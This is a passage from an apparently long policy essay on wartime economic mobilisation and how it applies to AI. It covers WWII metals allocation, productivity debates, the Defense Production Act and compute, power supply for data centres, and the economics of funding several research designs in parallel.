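Weitzman also found that prices work better when there are many independent producers, since some can expand while others cut back. If B″ is −4 and n similar producers have unrelated costs, each with a variance of 1, the advantage of prices becomes 0.5 − 2/n. It is zero with four producers and +0.3 with ten. This benefit depends on the costs being unrelated. In a war they tend to rise together because everybody needs the same metals and workers, so having ten producers is little better than having one. Weitzman also expected benefit curves to flatten over time as people found substitutes, which makes orders more attractive in a short emergency than in a long contest.

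The formula covers how much to produce, but by 1942 the pressing problem was how to divide a supply that nobody could increase quickly. Weitzman addressed this in a companion paper, *Is the Price System or Rationing More Effective in Getting a Commodity* (1974). Prices do better when needs differ widely or incomes are fairly equal. Rationing does better when needs are similar or incomes are very unequal, since a high bid may then reflect wealth more than need. A wartime military with an almost unlimited budget is an extreme case of unequal income.

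### Priority ratings lose their value

The United States first allocated materials by priority. In June 1940 Congress allowed military orders to go ahead of civilian ones, and officials soon graded the military orders from A-1 downwards. A supplier had to fill an A-1 order before an A-2 order. But the ratings set only the sequence in which orders were filled. Nobody limited how many top ratings the services could issue or compared the total with the metal available.

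An officer whose A-2 orders went unfilled had good reason to get them upgraded. As others did the same, an A-1 rating lost value, much as money does when a government prints too much of it. Officials split A-1 into ten grades, from A-1-a to A-1-j, but the top grades filled up too. In June 1942 they put a new series, AA-1 to AA-4, above all of these, and kept AAA for emergencies. Ratings also didn't show when a factory needed its metal, so one plant could use a high rating to stockpile steel while another stood idle for lack of it.

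The War Production Board, the agency that ran the industrial war effort from January 1942, then tried allotting metal to individual companies. Under its Production Requirements Plan, compulsory for large users from the summer of 1942, manufacturers reported their stocks and expected needs each quarter and the Board decided what each could have. This limited the total amount allotted, which the ratings had never done. But officials had to assess reports from thousands of firms, often without knowing which weapons a firm's parts would end up in, which was the problem Hayek had described.

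### The dispute over feasible targets

Part of the shortage came from the production targets. In January 1942 Roosevelt called for 60,000 aircraft that year and 125,000 the next, along with tens of thousands of tanks. Robert Nathan, who chaired the War Production Board's planning committee, and the economist Simon Kuznets checked whether the whole military programme was possible. Kuznets used the American national income statistics he had developed in the 1930s to estimate how much the economy could produce and how much of that it could divert to the war.

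They concluded that the services were asking for too much. General Brehon Somervell, who ran the Army's supply organisation, replied in September that their reports should be "carefully hidden from the eyes of thoughtful men". Many officers thought that ambitious targets spurred people on. Nathan and Kuznets answered that impossible ones would leave the country with half-built factories and with tanks that lacked parts. By October the programme for 1943 came to about $93 billion, nearly a quarter more than the roughly $75 billion the planners thought feasible. The Joint Chiefs of Staff cut it to about $80 billion.

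Central statistics worked well here, but the task suited them. Kuznets could show that the total was too large without knowing which workshop had a spare lathe. The error he corrected had also come from the centre, because the armed services could order one thing without giving up another.

### The Controlled Materials Plan

Ferdinand Eberstadt, an investment banker who had joined the War Production Board, designed the system that finally worked. The Board announced his Controlled Materials Plan in November 1942, began to phase it in during the spring of 1943 and had it fully running by July. It covered only steel, copper and aluminium, because nearly every weapon contained at least one of them. It worked like this:

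1. Each claimant agency, such as the Army, the Navy or the office for civilian supply, calculated how much of the three metals its programmes needed in the next quarter.
2. The Board compared the combined claims with the expected supply and cut them until they fitted.
3. Each agency divided its share among its programmes and main contractors.
4. The contractors passed part of their allotments to their subcontractors, who used them to order metal from the mills.

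The allotments worked like a second currency that the Board kept scarce. An admiral who wanted more steel for destroyers had to take it from another Navy programme or persuade the Board to reduce someone else's share. The Board did not need to know how a contractor built a gearbox, since the agency and the contractor worked out the details. The plan was still compulsory, but it centralised much less than the scheme it replaced and left many decisions to the people Hayek had wanted to make them.

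It is difficult to say how much of the improvement in 1943 came from the plan, because the Joint Chiefs had just cut the targets and new aluminium smelters were coming into production. The plan took full effect only four months before the war economy's peak, which *The economic consequences of U.S. mobilization for the Second World War* (Field, 2025) dates to November 1943.

### Did manufacturing become less efficient?

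American war production was enormous, but the economic historian Alexander Field thinks it was also increasingly inefficient. In *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948*, Field (2023) measured total factor productivity, or output relative to the combined input of labour and capital. In manufacturing, it rose by 3.05 percent a year from 1929 to 1941, then fell by 5.1 percent a year from 1941 to 1945, or nearly a fifth in all. In 1948 it was still about 9 percent below its 1941 level.

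Field mainly blames the fall in productivity on the abrupt change in what factories made. Companies replaced familiar machinery and learned to make unfamiliar products, then had to change again when the armed services wanted different ones. Field adds, in passages quoted by the blog Conversable Economist, that shortages, hoarding and interrupted production "plagued the war effort". Productivity recovered somewhat between 1942 and 1943 as workers gained experience, then fell again when a second round of product changes began in 1944.

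These figures depend on how one values weapons that had no market price. A B-29 bomber cost about three times as much as a B-24. If it was worth three B-24s, aircraft prices had not risen, but if it was worth only two, some of the extra cost was inflation and true output was lower. The government's wartime statisticians assumed that munitions prices were flat. Field accepts that his wartime estimates are less certain than his comparison of 1941 with 1948, when factories were again making mostly civilian goods. Yet the estimates for the war years bear most directly on how well wartime controls worked.

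The comparison with 1948 is limited in a different way, because it mostly measures the cost of equipping a country for a temporary purpose. Field found that output per hour hardly grew between 1941 and 1948, so the fall in total factor productivity comes almost entirely from growth in capital, including the plants the government had built. Many of the machines in those plants could make only one product and became scrap when the war ended. The figure would have been similar if a market had allocated the steel.

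The same difficulty applies to the fall in productivity in 1942. Hugh Rockoff (2025), in *Reflections on Alexander Field's The Economic Consequences of U.S. Mobilization*, recalls that when Ford replaced the Model T with the Model A in 1927, its output dropped from about 1.55 million cars in 1926 to 400,000, with no government planner involved. Much of the disruption in 1942 probably came from changing products so quickly. Hoarding is easier to blame on the controls, because a firm that doubts it will get next month's metal has a strong reason to take more now. The timing does not show whether the controls reduced productivity. Productivity dropped sharply in 1942, before the Controlled Materials Plan, but it also fell in 1944 and faster still in 1945, when the plan was in force. Field attributes part of the 1945 fall to demobilisation.

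Most of the symposium accepted Field's main finding, and Vincent Geloso contributed supporting evidence from Canada. Peter Meyer suggested that a less experienced workforce might have lowered productivity. Field replied that prior experience lost much of its value when the products changed. Robert Gordon, who did not contribute to the symposium, still doubted that productivity had fallen. Rockoff found the decline encouraging, because if the war economy was no miracle, other governments could repeat it with hard work and a great deal of money. He had in mind a conversion to renewable energy. He also calculated that Americans consumed more in every year of the war than in 1940.

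Evidence from individual aircraft plants points the other way. In *Learning by Necessity* (2024), the economist Ethan Ilzetzki used newly digitised wartime records to follow production lines as military strategy changed the demand for particular aircraft. Higher demand raised productivity, mainly in plants already near capacity. Managers there improved their methods, contracted out more work and reduced absenteeism.

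The two findings can both be true. Ilzetzki counted aircraft of a given type, while Field measured all of manufacturing, including the losses when plants switched products. Costs could fall on every production line and still be higher overall if factories kept starting new lines. For AI, this suggests that a large state order for something companies already make would do less harm than an order to switch to making something else.

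### German and Soviet war production

The United States was rich and safe from invasion, so its record is not a fair test of democracy against dictatorship. *Economics of the Second World War*, the symposium's introduction, credits a 1998 volume edited by Mark Harrison with helping to bring economic historians back to studying the world wars. The table uses Harrison's estimates for 1942 to 1944. The last column gives the highest share of national income that each country devoted to the war.

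| Country | GDP (US = 100) | Combat aircraft | Tanks | Peak war share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 100 | 153,000 | 86,000 | 42% |
| Britain | 26 | 62,000 | 21,000 | 55% |
| Soviet Union | 23 | 85,000 | 78,000 | 61% |
| Germany | 31 | 65,000 | 35,000 | 70% |

The Soviet Union made more than twice as many tanks as Germany and 30 percent more combat aircraft, with an economy about a quarter smaller. It almost matched American tank production with less than a quarter of American GDP. Soviet planners had prepared in the 1930s for war production, and they concentrated on long runs of a few simple designs. They could also cut civilian consumption to a level that no elected government would have survived.

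The table makes Soviet performance look somewhat better than it was. The United States was also building enough ships for two navies, and many of its aircraft were heavy bombers that cost far more than a Soviet fighter. Harrison estimates that Allied aid added about 5 percent to Soviet resources in 1942 and 10 percent in each of the next two years. He also found that the initial Soviet mobilisation owed more to emergency improvisation than to planning, and that it went too far. Weapons output soared in 1942 while steel, coal and electricity output collapsed, partly because of the invasion. The shortages eventually threatened the weapons factories too, and the leadership had to move resources back into basic industry.

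Dictatorship did not guarantee this kind of concentration in Germany. Adam Tooze's *The Wages of Destruction* (2006) describes how steel quotas inflated like the American ratings, because officials issued claims to more steel than the mills could deliver. Albert Speer, armaments minister from February 1942, tightened central control, and weapons output roughly tripled by mid-1944. He took the credit, but much of the growth came from investments made before his appointment. Lutz Budrass, Jonas Scherner and Jochen Streb (2010) found that productivity in the German aircraft industry rose throughout the war. They attributed this partly to fixed-price contracts, which gave companies a price incentive within a command economy by letting them keep whatever they saved on costs.

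All four countries rationed their main industrial metals, so no democracy won the Second World War without compulsory allocation (degree 4). This supports the claim that democracies need it in a total war. It also shows that democracies can allocate materials this way effectively, but it does not show that an autocracy will do it better.

### Would AI chips pass the test?

Some features of the AI supply chain resemble the conditions that favour allocation by order. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the advanced chips, and three companies make nearly all of the specialised memory used with them. Neither product has a good substitute, and a missing part can hold up an entire data centre.

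The benefit curve for compute, however, seems fairly gentle. A laboratory with 10 percent less compute can train a slightly smaller model or finish a little later. Buyers also have their own budgets and plans, so their bids partly reflect how much they expect to gain. Both facts favour allocating compute by price. The curve would become steep if everything depended on reaching some level of capability a few weeks before China, which is close to what Leopold Aschenbrenner believes. People who disagree about that will reasonably disagree about rationing chips.

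### The Defense Production Act

The legal basis for such rationing in the United States is the Defense Production Act (DPA). When President Truman signed it in 1950, he said it would help defence manufacturers get steel, aluminium and copper, as Nadia Schadlow records in *Rebooting Defense Production Act*. The Controlled Materials Plan, which his administration revived in 1951 for the Korean War, covered the same metals. According to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense, Congress let four of the act's original seven powers expire in 1953, including the powers to requisition property and to control prices and wages.

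The surviving priority power works through contracts. Orders rated DO rank below those rated DX but ahead of unrated orders. A company that normally supplies the item must generally accept a rated order, and must put the same rating on its own purchases, so the priority passes down the supply chain. The government still pays, and the law protects the company from lawsuits by customers whose orders it delays.

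This system is closer to the American one of 1941 than to the Controlled Materials Plan. It avoids the old inflation of ratings by having only two grades and keeping DX rare. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's proposal to give DX ratings to the AI supply chain would risk bringing that inflation back. AI orders would compete on equal terms with the weapons programmes that already hold DX ratings, and the rating would not help officials choose between two AI developers. It also cannot compel TSMC's factories in Taiwan to put these orders first, because the act does not bind foreign companies abroad.

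The act also allows the president to allocate materials, which comes closer to a quota. Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) explains that the president must find that a material is scarce and essential to national defence, and that the government cannot otherwise meet its needs without seriously disrupting the civilian market. The statute requires these findings only for controls on a material's general distribution, so the president would need them to ration chips across the economy but not to issue an ordinary priority order.

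In early December 2026 the priority power may have had less than a week left. Congress has to renew most of the Defense Production Act periodically, and the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) gives 30 September 2026 as the expiry date, set the previous December. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), a draft from August, moved that date to 11 December. GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reports that the stopgap law took effect in early September and also runs to 11 December. If the law kept the draft's clause, the priority power would expire that day too. The act had previously lapsed in October and November 2025.

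A House bill would renew the act for five years but limit the priority power to declared national emergencies, declared natural disasters and public health emergencies. The committee approved the bill 41 to 0 in April, but by mid-August no senator had introduced a matching one. The limit might not restrain a determined president much, because presidents can declare national emergencies themselves.

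Most of the prominent uses of the act in 2026 involved money rather than compulsion. On 20 April President Trump issued five determinations that let the Energy Department offer grants, loans and purchase commitments for energy projects, including the power grid, according to the law firm Pillsbury. In October his administration used the act to try to increase petrol and diesel production, though CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas* reported that experts doubted it would help. These uses are degree 3 at most. In *The Defense Production Act*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Colin Grabow (2026) complains that presidents of both parties have stretched the meaning of national defence to subsidise industries they favour. A government that wanted to use the act for AI would therefore have recent precedents for financing companies, but few for giving them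 orders.

### The act and AI companies

The first significant use of the act on AI developers was to obtain information. President Biden's October 2023 order used it to make companies report their plans for very large training runs and their safety test results. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) suggests a much more drastic use of the act, in which the government could both compel developers to accept its contracts and take control of the supply of compute. If it claimed enough chips, nobody outside its project could train a frontier model. The companies would remain private, but the effect would be close to nationalisation. She notes that it is disputed whether the act could support this, particularly without the approval of Congress or the courts. If it could, a quota on chips would be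 a route from degree 4 to degree 5.

The Pentagon came closest to using compulsion in February 2026, in a dispute with Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. It wanted to use the models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic insisted on keeping its restrictions against mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set a deadline, and officials threatened to invoke the DPA or label the company a supply-chain risk. Wyatte Grantham-Philips (2026), in *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon's Anthropic ultimatum*, noted that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had repeatedly raised ethical concerns about unchecked government use of AI. Amodei also objected that the threats contradicted each other, since invoking the DPA implied that Anthropic's model was essential to national security, while the supply-chain label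 implied that the company was a danger to it.

The Pentagon chose to label Anthropic a "supply-chain risk", and a federal appeals court upheld the designation on 25 September (Federal Times, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The label more typically goes to companies suspected of ties to hostile governments (John Croxton, *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*, 2026). As of early December 2026, the government was not publicly known to have used the Defense Production Act's priority power to force a frontier developer to supply a model.

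The dispute was over Anthropic's terms of supply and had little to do with scarcity, since the Pentagon was not waiting behind other customers for access to Claude. The Pentagon argued that a contractor should not decide which lawful military operations its product may support. A priority rating moves an order to the front of the queue for something a company already sells. It is a separate legal question whether a rating can also make the company sell a different product or drop its conditions of use, and the Pentagon left that question unanswered by choosing the label.

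## Electricity and construction for AI data centres

If the state needs to take charge of any input to AI, electricity is a likely one. Technology companies can raise hundreds of billions of dollars, but they can't order a county to accept a power line or a factory to deliver a transformer early. The largest AI data centres draw a gigawatt (GW) or more, about the output of a big nuclear reactor, and their owners want that power within a year or two. American utilities are used to planning over five or ten years, and they sold slightly less electricity in 2020 than in 2007.

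### The comparison with China

*Navigating the AI-Energy Nexus with Geopolitical Insight*, a RAND working paper (Kalra, Wang and Arciniegas Rueda, 2025), compares two long-distance power lines. China's Jinping–Sunan line runs 1,287 miles from dams in Sichuan to the east coast and can carry 7.2 GW. State-owned companies built it in under three years, from 2009 to 2012. The American TransWest Express is to carry 3 GW of wind power 732 miles from Wyoming to the Southwest, and its developers took more than 15 years to get from proposal to groundbreaking in 2023. China's government ordered its long-distance lines, made state-owned companies bear the cost and compelled eastern provinces to buy the western power. An American company can't match this with money alone, because every state on the route can delay the line.

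The comparison makes the difference look larger than it was because it sets Chinese construction time against American time before construction. But China also builds far more lines. It completed 47,529 km of line at 220 kilovolts or above in 2025 and spent 639.5 billion yuan (about $90 billion) on its grid, according to *我国新能源新增发电量占全社会新增用电量97.1%* (丁, 孙 and 杨, 2026). The United States completed roughly 500 km at 345 kilovolts or above in 2024. The difference in voltage thresholds is too small to explain the gap.

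Two earlier arguments in this debate also make the case for state direction stronger here. Hayek's argument that markets discover what works is weaker, because engineers already know how to build power lines. Weitzman's ball-bearing problem applies almost exactly, since a site full of chips earns nothing while it waits for one transformer. The Washington think tank IFP estimated in 2024 that staying at the frontier would probably require five-gigawatt clusters within five years, so delays could soon matter even more.

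The figures for new generating capacity are just as lopsided:

| | United States | China |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Added in 2025 | 53 GW | 543 GW |
| Solar's share of that | 27 GW | 315 GW |
| Added in 2026 so far | 28 GW (January–June) | 270 GW (January–October) |

The American figures for 2025 come from *New U.S. electric generating capacity expected to reach a record high* (2026) by the EIA, the government's energy statistics agency. The American figure for 2026 is the sum of the main plant types in Inside Climate News' *So Much Solar*. AFP (2026) reported China's official total for 2025. China's 2026 figure is the 4,160 GW at the end of October in Yicai's *国家能源局：截至10月底全国累计发电装机容量41.6亿千瓦 同比增长10.9%* (2026) minus the 3,890 GW in Xinhua's *Solar leads growth in China's power generation capacity* (2026).

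China therefore added ten times as much power capacity as the United States in 2025. The American total includes 15 GW of batteries, which store power but don't generate it. Without them, the ratio is fourteen to one.

The gap between Chinese and American capacity additions has since narrowed. The growth rates in the official totals imply that China added about 400 GW in the first ten months of 2025, so its pace fell by roughly a third in 2026. Much of the earlier surge came from a rush to finish solar farms before Beijing ended guaranteed prices for new ones in June 2025. Inside Climate News' *Solar and Batteries Lead US Power Plant Additions by a Lot* puts American additions at 22.3 GW in the first half of 2025, and they rose by about a quarter in the first half of 2026.

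American developers planned to add 86 GW of generating capacity in 2026, but such plans can slip. In August 2025 they expected to add 64 GW that year, according to EIA's *U.S. developers report half of new electric generating capacity* (2025), but they built 53 GW. The first half of 2025 accounted for 42 percent of that year's total. If the first half of 2026 accounts for the same share, the full-year total would be about 66 GW, still a record.

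### How much power does AI need?

A country with more power stations doesn't necessarily have more electricity to use. Yicai reports that the average Chinese plant ran for 2,406 hours, or a third of the time, in the first ten months of 2026, which was 214 hours less than a year earlier. Capacity grew 10.9 percent, but output from large producers rose only 1.8 percent. The pattern is clearest for coal. *New coal plants hit '10-year' global high in 2025* (Lempriere, 2026) reports that coal generation fell sharply in China and India while the two countries built 95 percent of the world's new coal plants.

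Idle power plants are expensive, but they are useful to data-centre developers. Rui Ma, who writes about Chinese technology, told Fortune (2025) that people in China treat power for AI as a "solved problem", though she said she isn't an energy expert. In her newsletter, Ma claims that China has added at least twenty times the power its AI sector will need over the next five years. But China is short of advanced chips, so even a huge site like Huawei's at Horinger has comparatively little compute. Spare electricity would give China a decisive advantage only if it caught up in chips.

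The United States has to power AI from a grid with less spare capacity. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* puts the capacity of the world's AI data centres at about 30 GW in late 2025, which is less than the United States added to its grid that year. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated in 2024 that all American data centres, including those that do no AI, used 176 terawatt-hours in 2023 (an average of 20 GW) and would use between 325 and 580 terawatt-hours in 2028 (an average of 37 to 66 GW).

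The range is wide partly because developers often ask several utilities to connect the same project. Delays add uncertainty about when a data centre will start drawing power. Utility Dive's article collection *Data Centers and the US Grid* includes a warning about this from NERC, which sets reliability standards for the grid.

Uncertainty about demand weakens the argument that a planner already knows what to build. A planner who prepared for 66 GW of demand and got 37 GW would leave a lot of capacity idle, and households would pay for much of it through their electricity bills. The Defense Plant Corporation faced a similar risk before 1942, until the war guaranteed demand.

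### From empty land to a working data centre

The Stargate campus at Abilene, Texas, went up quickly. Crusoe, a data-centre developer, started building in June 2024 for Oracle, which rents the computing to OpenAI. The first AI servers arrived a year later, and OpenAI was using them by September 2025. Crusoe planned eight buildings drawing 1.2 GW by mid-2026.

Much of the slow work was already done. Lancium, an energy company, controlled the land and had spent several years preparing it for bitcoin mining, which also needs a large grid connection. Local governments offered tax relief. Crusoe sought a state air permit for about 360 megawatts (0.36 GW) of gas turbines on the site so it would not depend entirely on the grid. The cooling system recirculates its water, so it uses little after the first filling.

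A developer without that preparation faces much longer waits:

| Step | Typical wait | Who controls it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Land and zoning | Months to more than a year | City or county |
| Air permit for a large gas plant | Up to a year after a complete application | State or local agency, under federal law |
| Grid connection | Up to seven years in Virginia | Utility and regional grid operator |
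| Large transformer | About two and a half years (mid-2025) | Manufacturers |
| Large gas turbine | Around four years (2025) | Mainly GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi |
| Cooling equipment | Usually under a year | Manufacturers; local utility for water |
| Construction until 1 GW is running | One to 3.6 years | Developer |

The Virginia figure comes from an opinion piece by the technology writer Azeem Azhar. The transformer figure is an average from the consultancy Wood Mackenzie. A developer can go through several steps at once, so the total wait is shorter than the sum of the individual waits, and the slowest step usually determines the opening date.

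These waits help explain why published timelines for American projects seem to conflict. IEEE ComSoc's *China vs U.S* says Chinese projects take months from planning to operation, while American ones take years. But Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, and GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) gives Epoch's range for American projects as just over one year to about 3.6 years. Epoch starts counting when satellite images or permits show that a developer has begun clearing land or building. By then the developer has usually found a site and applied for power, so Epoch's figures may not include any of the years spent waiting for a grid connection.

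### What companies did for themselves

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, did not wait for the grid. In 2024 it put 100,000 AI chips into a disused appliance factory in Memphis, Tennessee, and had this data centre, Colossus, working in 122 days. The local utility could not supply enough power at first, so xAI brought in gas turbines on trailers. By the spring of 2025, when the site had about 200,000 chips, Epoch AI put the cost of its hardware at around $7 billion.

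Building Colossus so quickly added to pollution nearby. In the spring of 2025 environmental campaigners photographed 35 turbines at the site, although xAI had applied for permits for only 15. The company maintained that it could run temporary turbines for up to a year without a permit. Residents of Boxtown, a mostly Black neighbourhood nearby where the air was already poor, objected to the pollution. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, threatened to sue, and in July 2025 the county health department issued a permit for 15 turbines. Colossus was also not entirely a private achievement, because its grid power comes from the federally owned Tennessee Valley Authority.

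The cost of idle chips explains why companies go to such lengths. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* estimates that a typical site costs $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, including $30 billion for computing hardware. If the hardware is useful for five years, leaving it idle wastes $500 million a month. A new one-gigawatt gas power station cost about $2.5 billion in 2025, so a five-month delay costs as much as the power station. Companies can therefore afford to pay far more for electricity than most other customers, provided it is available.

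Technology companies are now planning power plants of a size that only utilities used to build. Amazon has confirmed that it intends to be the main user of a proposed 7.6 GW gas plant in Texas, according to Inside Climate News. McCarthy (2026) notes in *Solar and storage still dominate US power plant construction* that Amazon and OpenAI each plan a gas plant that could exceed all the gas capacity the US built in 2025, but that neither plant is certain to go ahead. Only 2.7 GW of new gas capacity started up in the first half of 2026, while solar, batteries and wind made up 90 percent of what developers completed.

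A cheaper way to get power sooner is to use the grid outside peak hours. Utilities build for a few hours of peak demand a year and have spare capacity for most of the rest. Researchers at Duke University calculated in 2025 that American grids could take on about 76 GW of new demand if those customers gave up 0.25 percent of their annual consumption at the busiest times. The calculation left out bottlenecks in particular power lines, so the real figure is probably lower, but the 76 GW estimate is higher than Berkeley's highest forecast for the growth in data-centre demand to 2028.

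### Federal measures in 2025 and 2026

Most federal action has been at degree 1, general rules. *The Rise of AI*, from the National Center for Energy Analytics, notes that the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called on the private sector to build the infrastructure and the power for it. President Trump also ordered agencies to speed up environmental reviews for large data centres and to offer federal land. His order replaced a similar one on land that President Biden had issued in January 2025. The Energy Department picked four of its own sites, including Oak Ridge, where the Manhattan Project enriched uranium. Unlike in the Manhattan Project, private companies are to pay for the buildings, so the measure remains at degree 1.

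Federal lending reaches degree 3 or comes close to it. In November 2025 the Energy Department lent $1 billion to Constellation, a power company, to restart a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Microsoft had already agreed to buy the output for 20 years. The Defense Production Act determinations of April 2026 allow similar support for grid equipment.

Emergency orders belong at degree 4. Under the Federal Power Act, the energy secretary can order a power plant to run for up to 90 days at a time. In May 2025, days before the Campbell coal plant in Michigan was due to close, he ordered it to stay open, and he has renewed the order repeatedly. The plant's owner put the net cost through September at $80 million, to be recovered from electricity customers across the region. Such orders can keep old plants running through a shortage, but they don't add new plants or give data centres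 priority.

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees interstate electricity markets, has tried to speed up grid connections. On 18 June 2026 it told six regional grid operators to reform or justify their terms for connecting large users, according to Industrial Info Resources' *FERC to RTOs*. Commissioner David LaCerte said FERC would dictate solutions if the operators failed to find them (Howland, 2026, *6 takeaways from FERC’s data center interconnection decision*). The orders bind the operators but remain at degree 1 because companies still decide what to build.

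PJM, the grid operator for a region that includes Virginia's data centres, wanted to be able to cut power to large users that had not brought enough new generation to match their demand. In October, FERC rejected most of the plan because it intruded on the states' powers and appeared discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*).

By mid-November five grid operators had filed separate reforms, which Patel (2026) calls sweeping in *Five Grid Operators Respond to FERC With Distinct Plans for Large-Load Integration*. PJM proposed to study new users and new power plants together in a one-year review, according to Howland (2026), in *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*. Other operators focused on flexible demand and on rules for customers that bring their own capacity. Savalia (2026), in *What data center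 developers need to know about FERC’s large load directives*, had predicted in July that customers willing to cut their use at busy times would get power sooner. The result disappointed developers who had hoped for one fast national process, and Allsup (2026), in *Data centers aren’t getting the federal fast lane they hoped for*, found the rules more fractured than ever.

### Too little command or too many obstacles?

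When a power line takes fifteen years to get built, supporters of top-down mobilisation conclude that the state should have ordered its construction, while opponents conclude that the state should have stopped obstructing it. China's record can't settle the argument, because its government both orders construction and overrides local objections, and either could explain why China builds quickly.

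The two diagnoses predict different behaviour by investors. If the problem is too little government direction, investors should hold back even when they have permission to build, as Curtiss-Wright did in 1940. If the problem is rules, investors should already have the money and be waiting to build, and construction should be faster where the rules are lighter.

The evidence mostly suggests that rules are what limit the construction of power plants. In late 2024 developers were waiting to connect 2.6 terawatts of new capacity, mostly wind, solar and batteries, which Azhar says would roughly triple the national total. Developers have historically completed less than a fifth of the capacity they applied to connect, but even a fifth of 2.6 terawatts is 520 gigawatts, about ten years of construction at the 2025 rate.

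Texas, New Mexico and Arizona accounted for about half of new American capacity in the first half of 2026. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* says that companies favour states like Texas for their abundant gas and lighter regulation. Gas, sun and cheap land would attract developers to Texas under any rules, so its popularity doesn't isolate the effect of regulation. Illinois is better evidence of that effect, since it has less sun and still completed more solar projects than any other state. Inside Climate News credits state laws that encourage small and medium-sized solar farms, a degree 1 policy.

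People who blame the rules disagree about which ones. The National Center for Energy Analytics blames policies that it says assumed low growth and tried to replace existing energy sources. McCarthy blames the Trump administration, which in 2026 froze permits for clean energy, phased out tax credits and imposed tariffs that raise the cost of solar. These measures hinder the types of power plant that Americans are completing fastest. They also weaken the case for mobilisation, because the officials who froze the permits would also direct a mobilised power sector.

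Changing permit rules won't relieve shortages of equipment such as transformers. *An Inflection Point for the U.S. Power Sector* (Taylor and Reolfi, 2026) lists the supply of gas turbines among the main obstacles to new fossil-fuel plants. Turbine makers expanded for an American gas boom around 2000 and suffered when orders collapsed, so they have been cautious about expanding again. Machine-tool makers were also wary of expanding in 1940, and the Defense Plant Corporation overcame their fear with guaranteed orders.

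A federal advisory council proposed something similar for transformers in 2024, with the government as buyer of last resort. This would be at degree 2 or 3, and could cost the government little if demand held up. A priority rating at degree 4 would only change which customers waited, though that could still help if AI data centres were more urgent than the hospitals or housing they displaced.

Long-distance power lines need a central authority to set the route and divide the cost, whether one calls that ordering the line built or removing an obstacle to it. A line from Wyoming to Nevada brings little benefit to the states in between, which have good reason to refuse it or demand payment. FERC can approve an interstate gas pipeline over a state's objections, but it has only a narrow backup power to do so for electric lines. A new administration can also withdraw federal support. In July 2025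 the Energy Department cancelled a conditional $4.9 billion loan guarantee for the Grain Belt Express, a line planned to carry power east from Kansas.

Texas has shown that a democracy can plan such lines without running the power industry. Under a 2005 law, its regulators chose zones for wind farms, approved a network to serve them and assigned the lines to transmission companies. The companies built about 3,600 miles for roughly $7 billion and recovered the cost through customers' bills. Wind developers decided for themselves what to build in the zones. The network was complete by early 2014, about five years after regulators approved the plan, but all of it lay within one state and under one regulator.

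## Running one design or several in parallel

Researchers often start without knowing whether a design will work, unlike engineers planning a power line. In 1942 nobody knew which method of making material for an atomic bomb would work, and in 2026 nobody knows which methods, if any, will lead to superintelligence. A government in this position can fund only the most promising design, fund several at once (parallel development), or leave the choice to independent investors.

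How many designs to try is a separate question from who should choose them. Many investors can all back the same design, and a central programme can fund several. The Manhattan Project's leaders funded several rival designs, which people tend to forget when they cite it as proof of what a single plan can do.

### The arithmetic of several attempts

Suppose that one attempt with the whole budget has a 50 percent chance of success, and that an attempt with a third of the budget has a 30 percent chance. If three smaller attempts fail for unrelated reasons, the chance that all three fail is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34 percent. Splitting the budget therefore gives about a 66 percent chance that at least one attempt succeeds, compared with 50 percent for the single large attempt.

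The advantage shrinks if the attempts can fail for the same reason. Suppose there is a 40 percent chance of some obstacle that would defeat all three, such as a material nobody can make. Without the obstacle, each attempt has an even chance, so each still succeeds 30 percent of the time (0.6 × 0.5). But the chance that at least one of the three succeeds is now 0.6 × (1 − 0.5³), or 52.5 percent. That is hardly better than the single large attempt's 50 percent, assuming that figure already allows for the same obstacle.

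| Attempts at 30% each | Unrelated failures | 40% chance of a shared obstacle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 51% | 45% |
| 3 | 66% | 53% |
| 4 | 76% | 56% |
| 5 | 83% | 58% |

Each further attempt adds less than the one before, and if all the attempts share an obstacle, the total cannot rise above 60 percent. RAND Corporation economists, who studied weapons development for the US Air Force in the 1950s, concluded that the benefit falls off rapidly beyond three or four attempts (Lenfle 2011, *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty*).

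Trying several designs in parallel can cost little more than developing one. In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (1959), the RAND economist Richard Nelson recommended running designs side by side only in the early, cheaper stages and dropping the weaker ones as evidence came in. If a preliminary study costs $5 million and full development $95 million, studying three designs and finishing one costs $110 million, only 10 percent more than picking one at the start. This works only if the early stage shows which design is better. Nelson thought the method best suited projects where too little was known scientifically to choose with confidence and there was no time to try the designs one after another. With more time, he would have spent the money on basic research first.

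### Who should choose the projects?

Anyone who funds research will reject some good ideas and accept some bad ones. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1985) compares two ways of organising people who make such mistakes. In a hierarchy, two bureaus review a project in turn, and both must approve it. In a polyarchy, two firms decide separately, and a project that one firm rejects can go to the other.

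Suppose that each reviewer approves 80 percent of good projects and 40 percent of bad ones:

| | Good projects funded | Bad projects funded |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both must approve | 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% | 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% |
| Either can approve | 1 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 96% | 1 − 0.6 × 0.6 = 64% |

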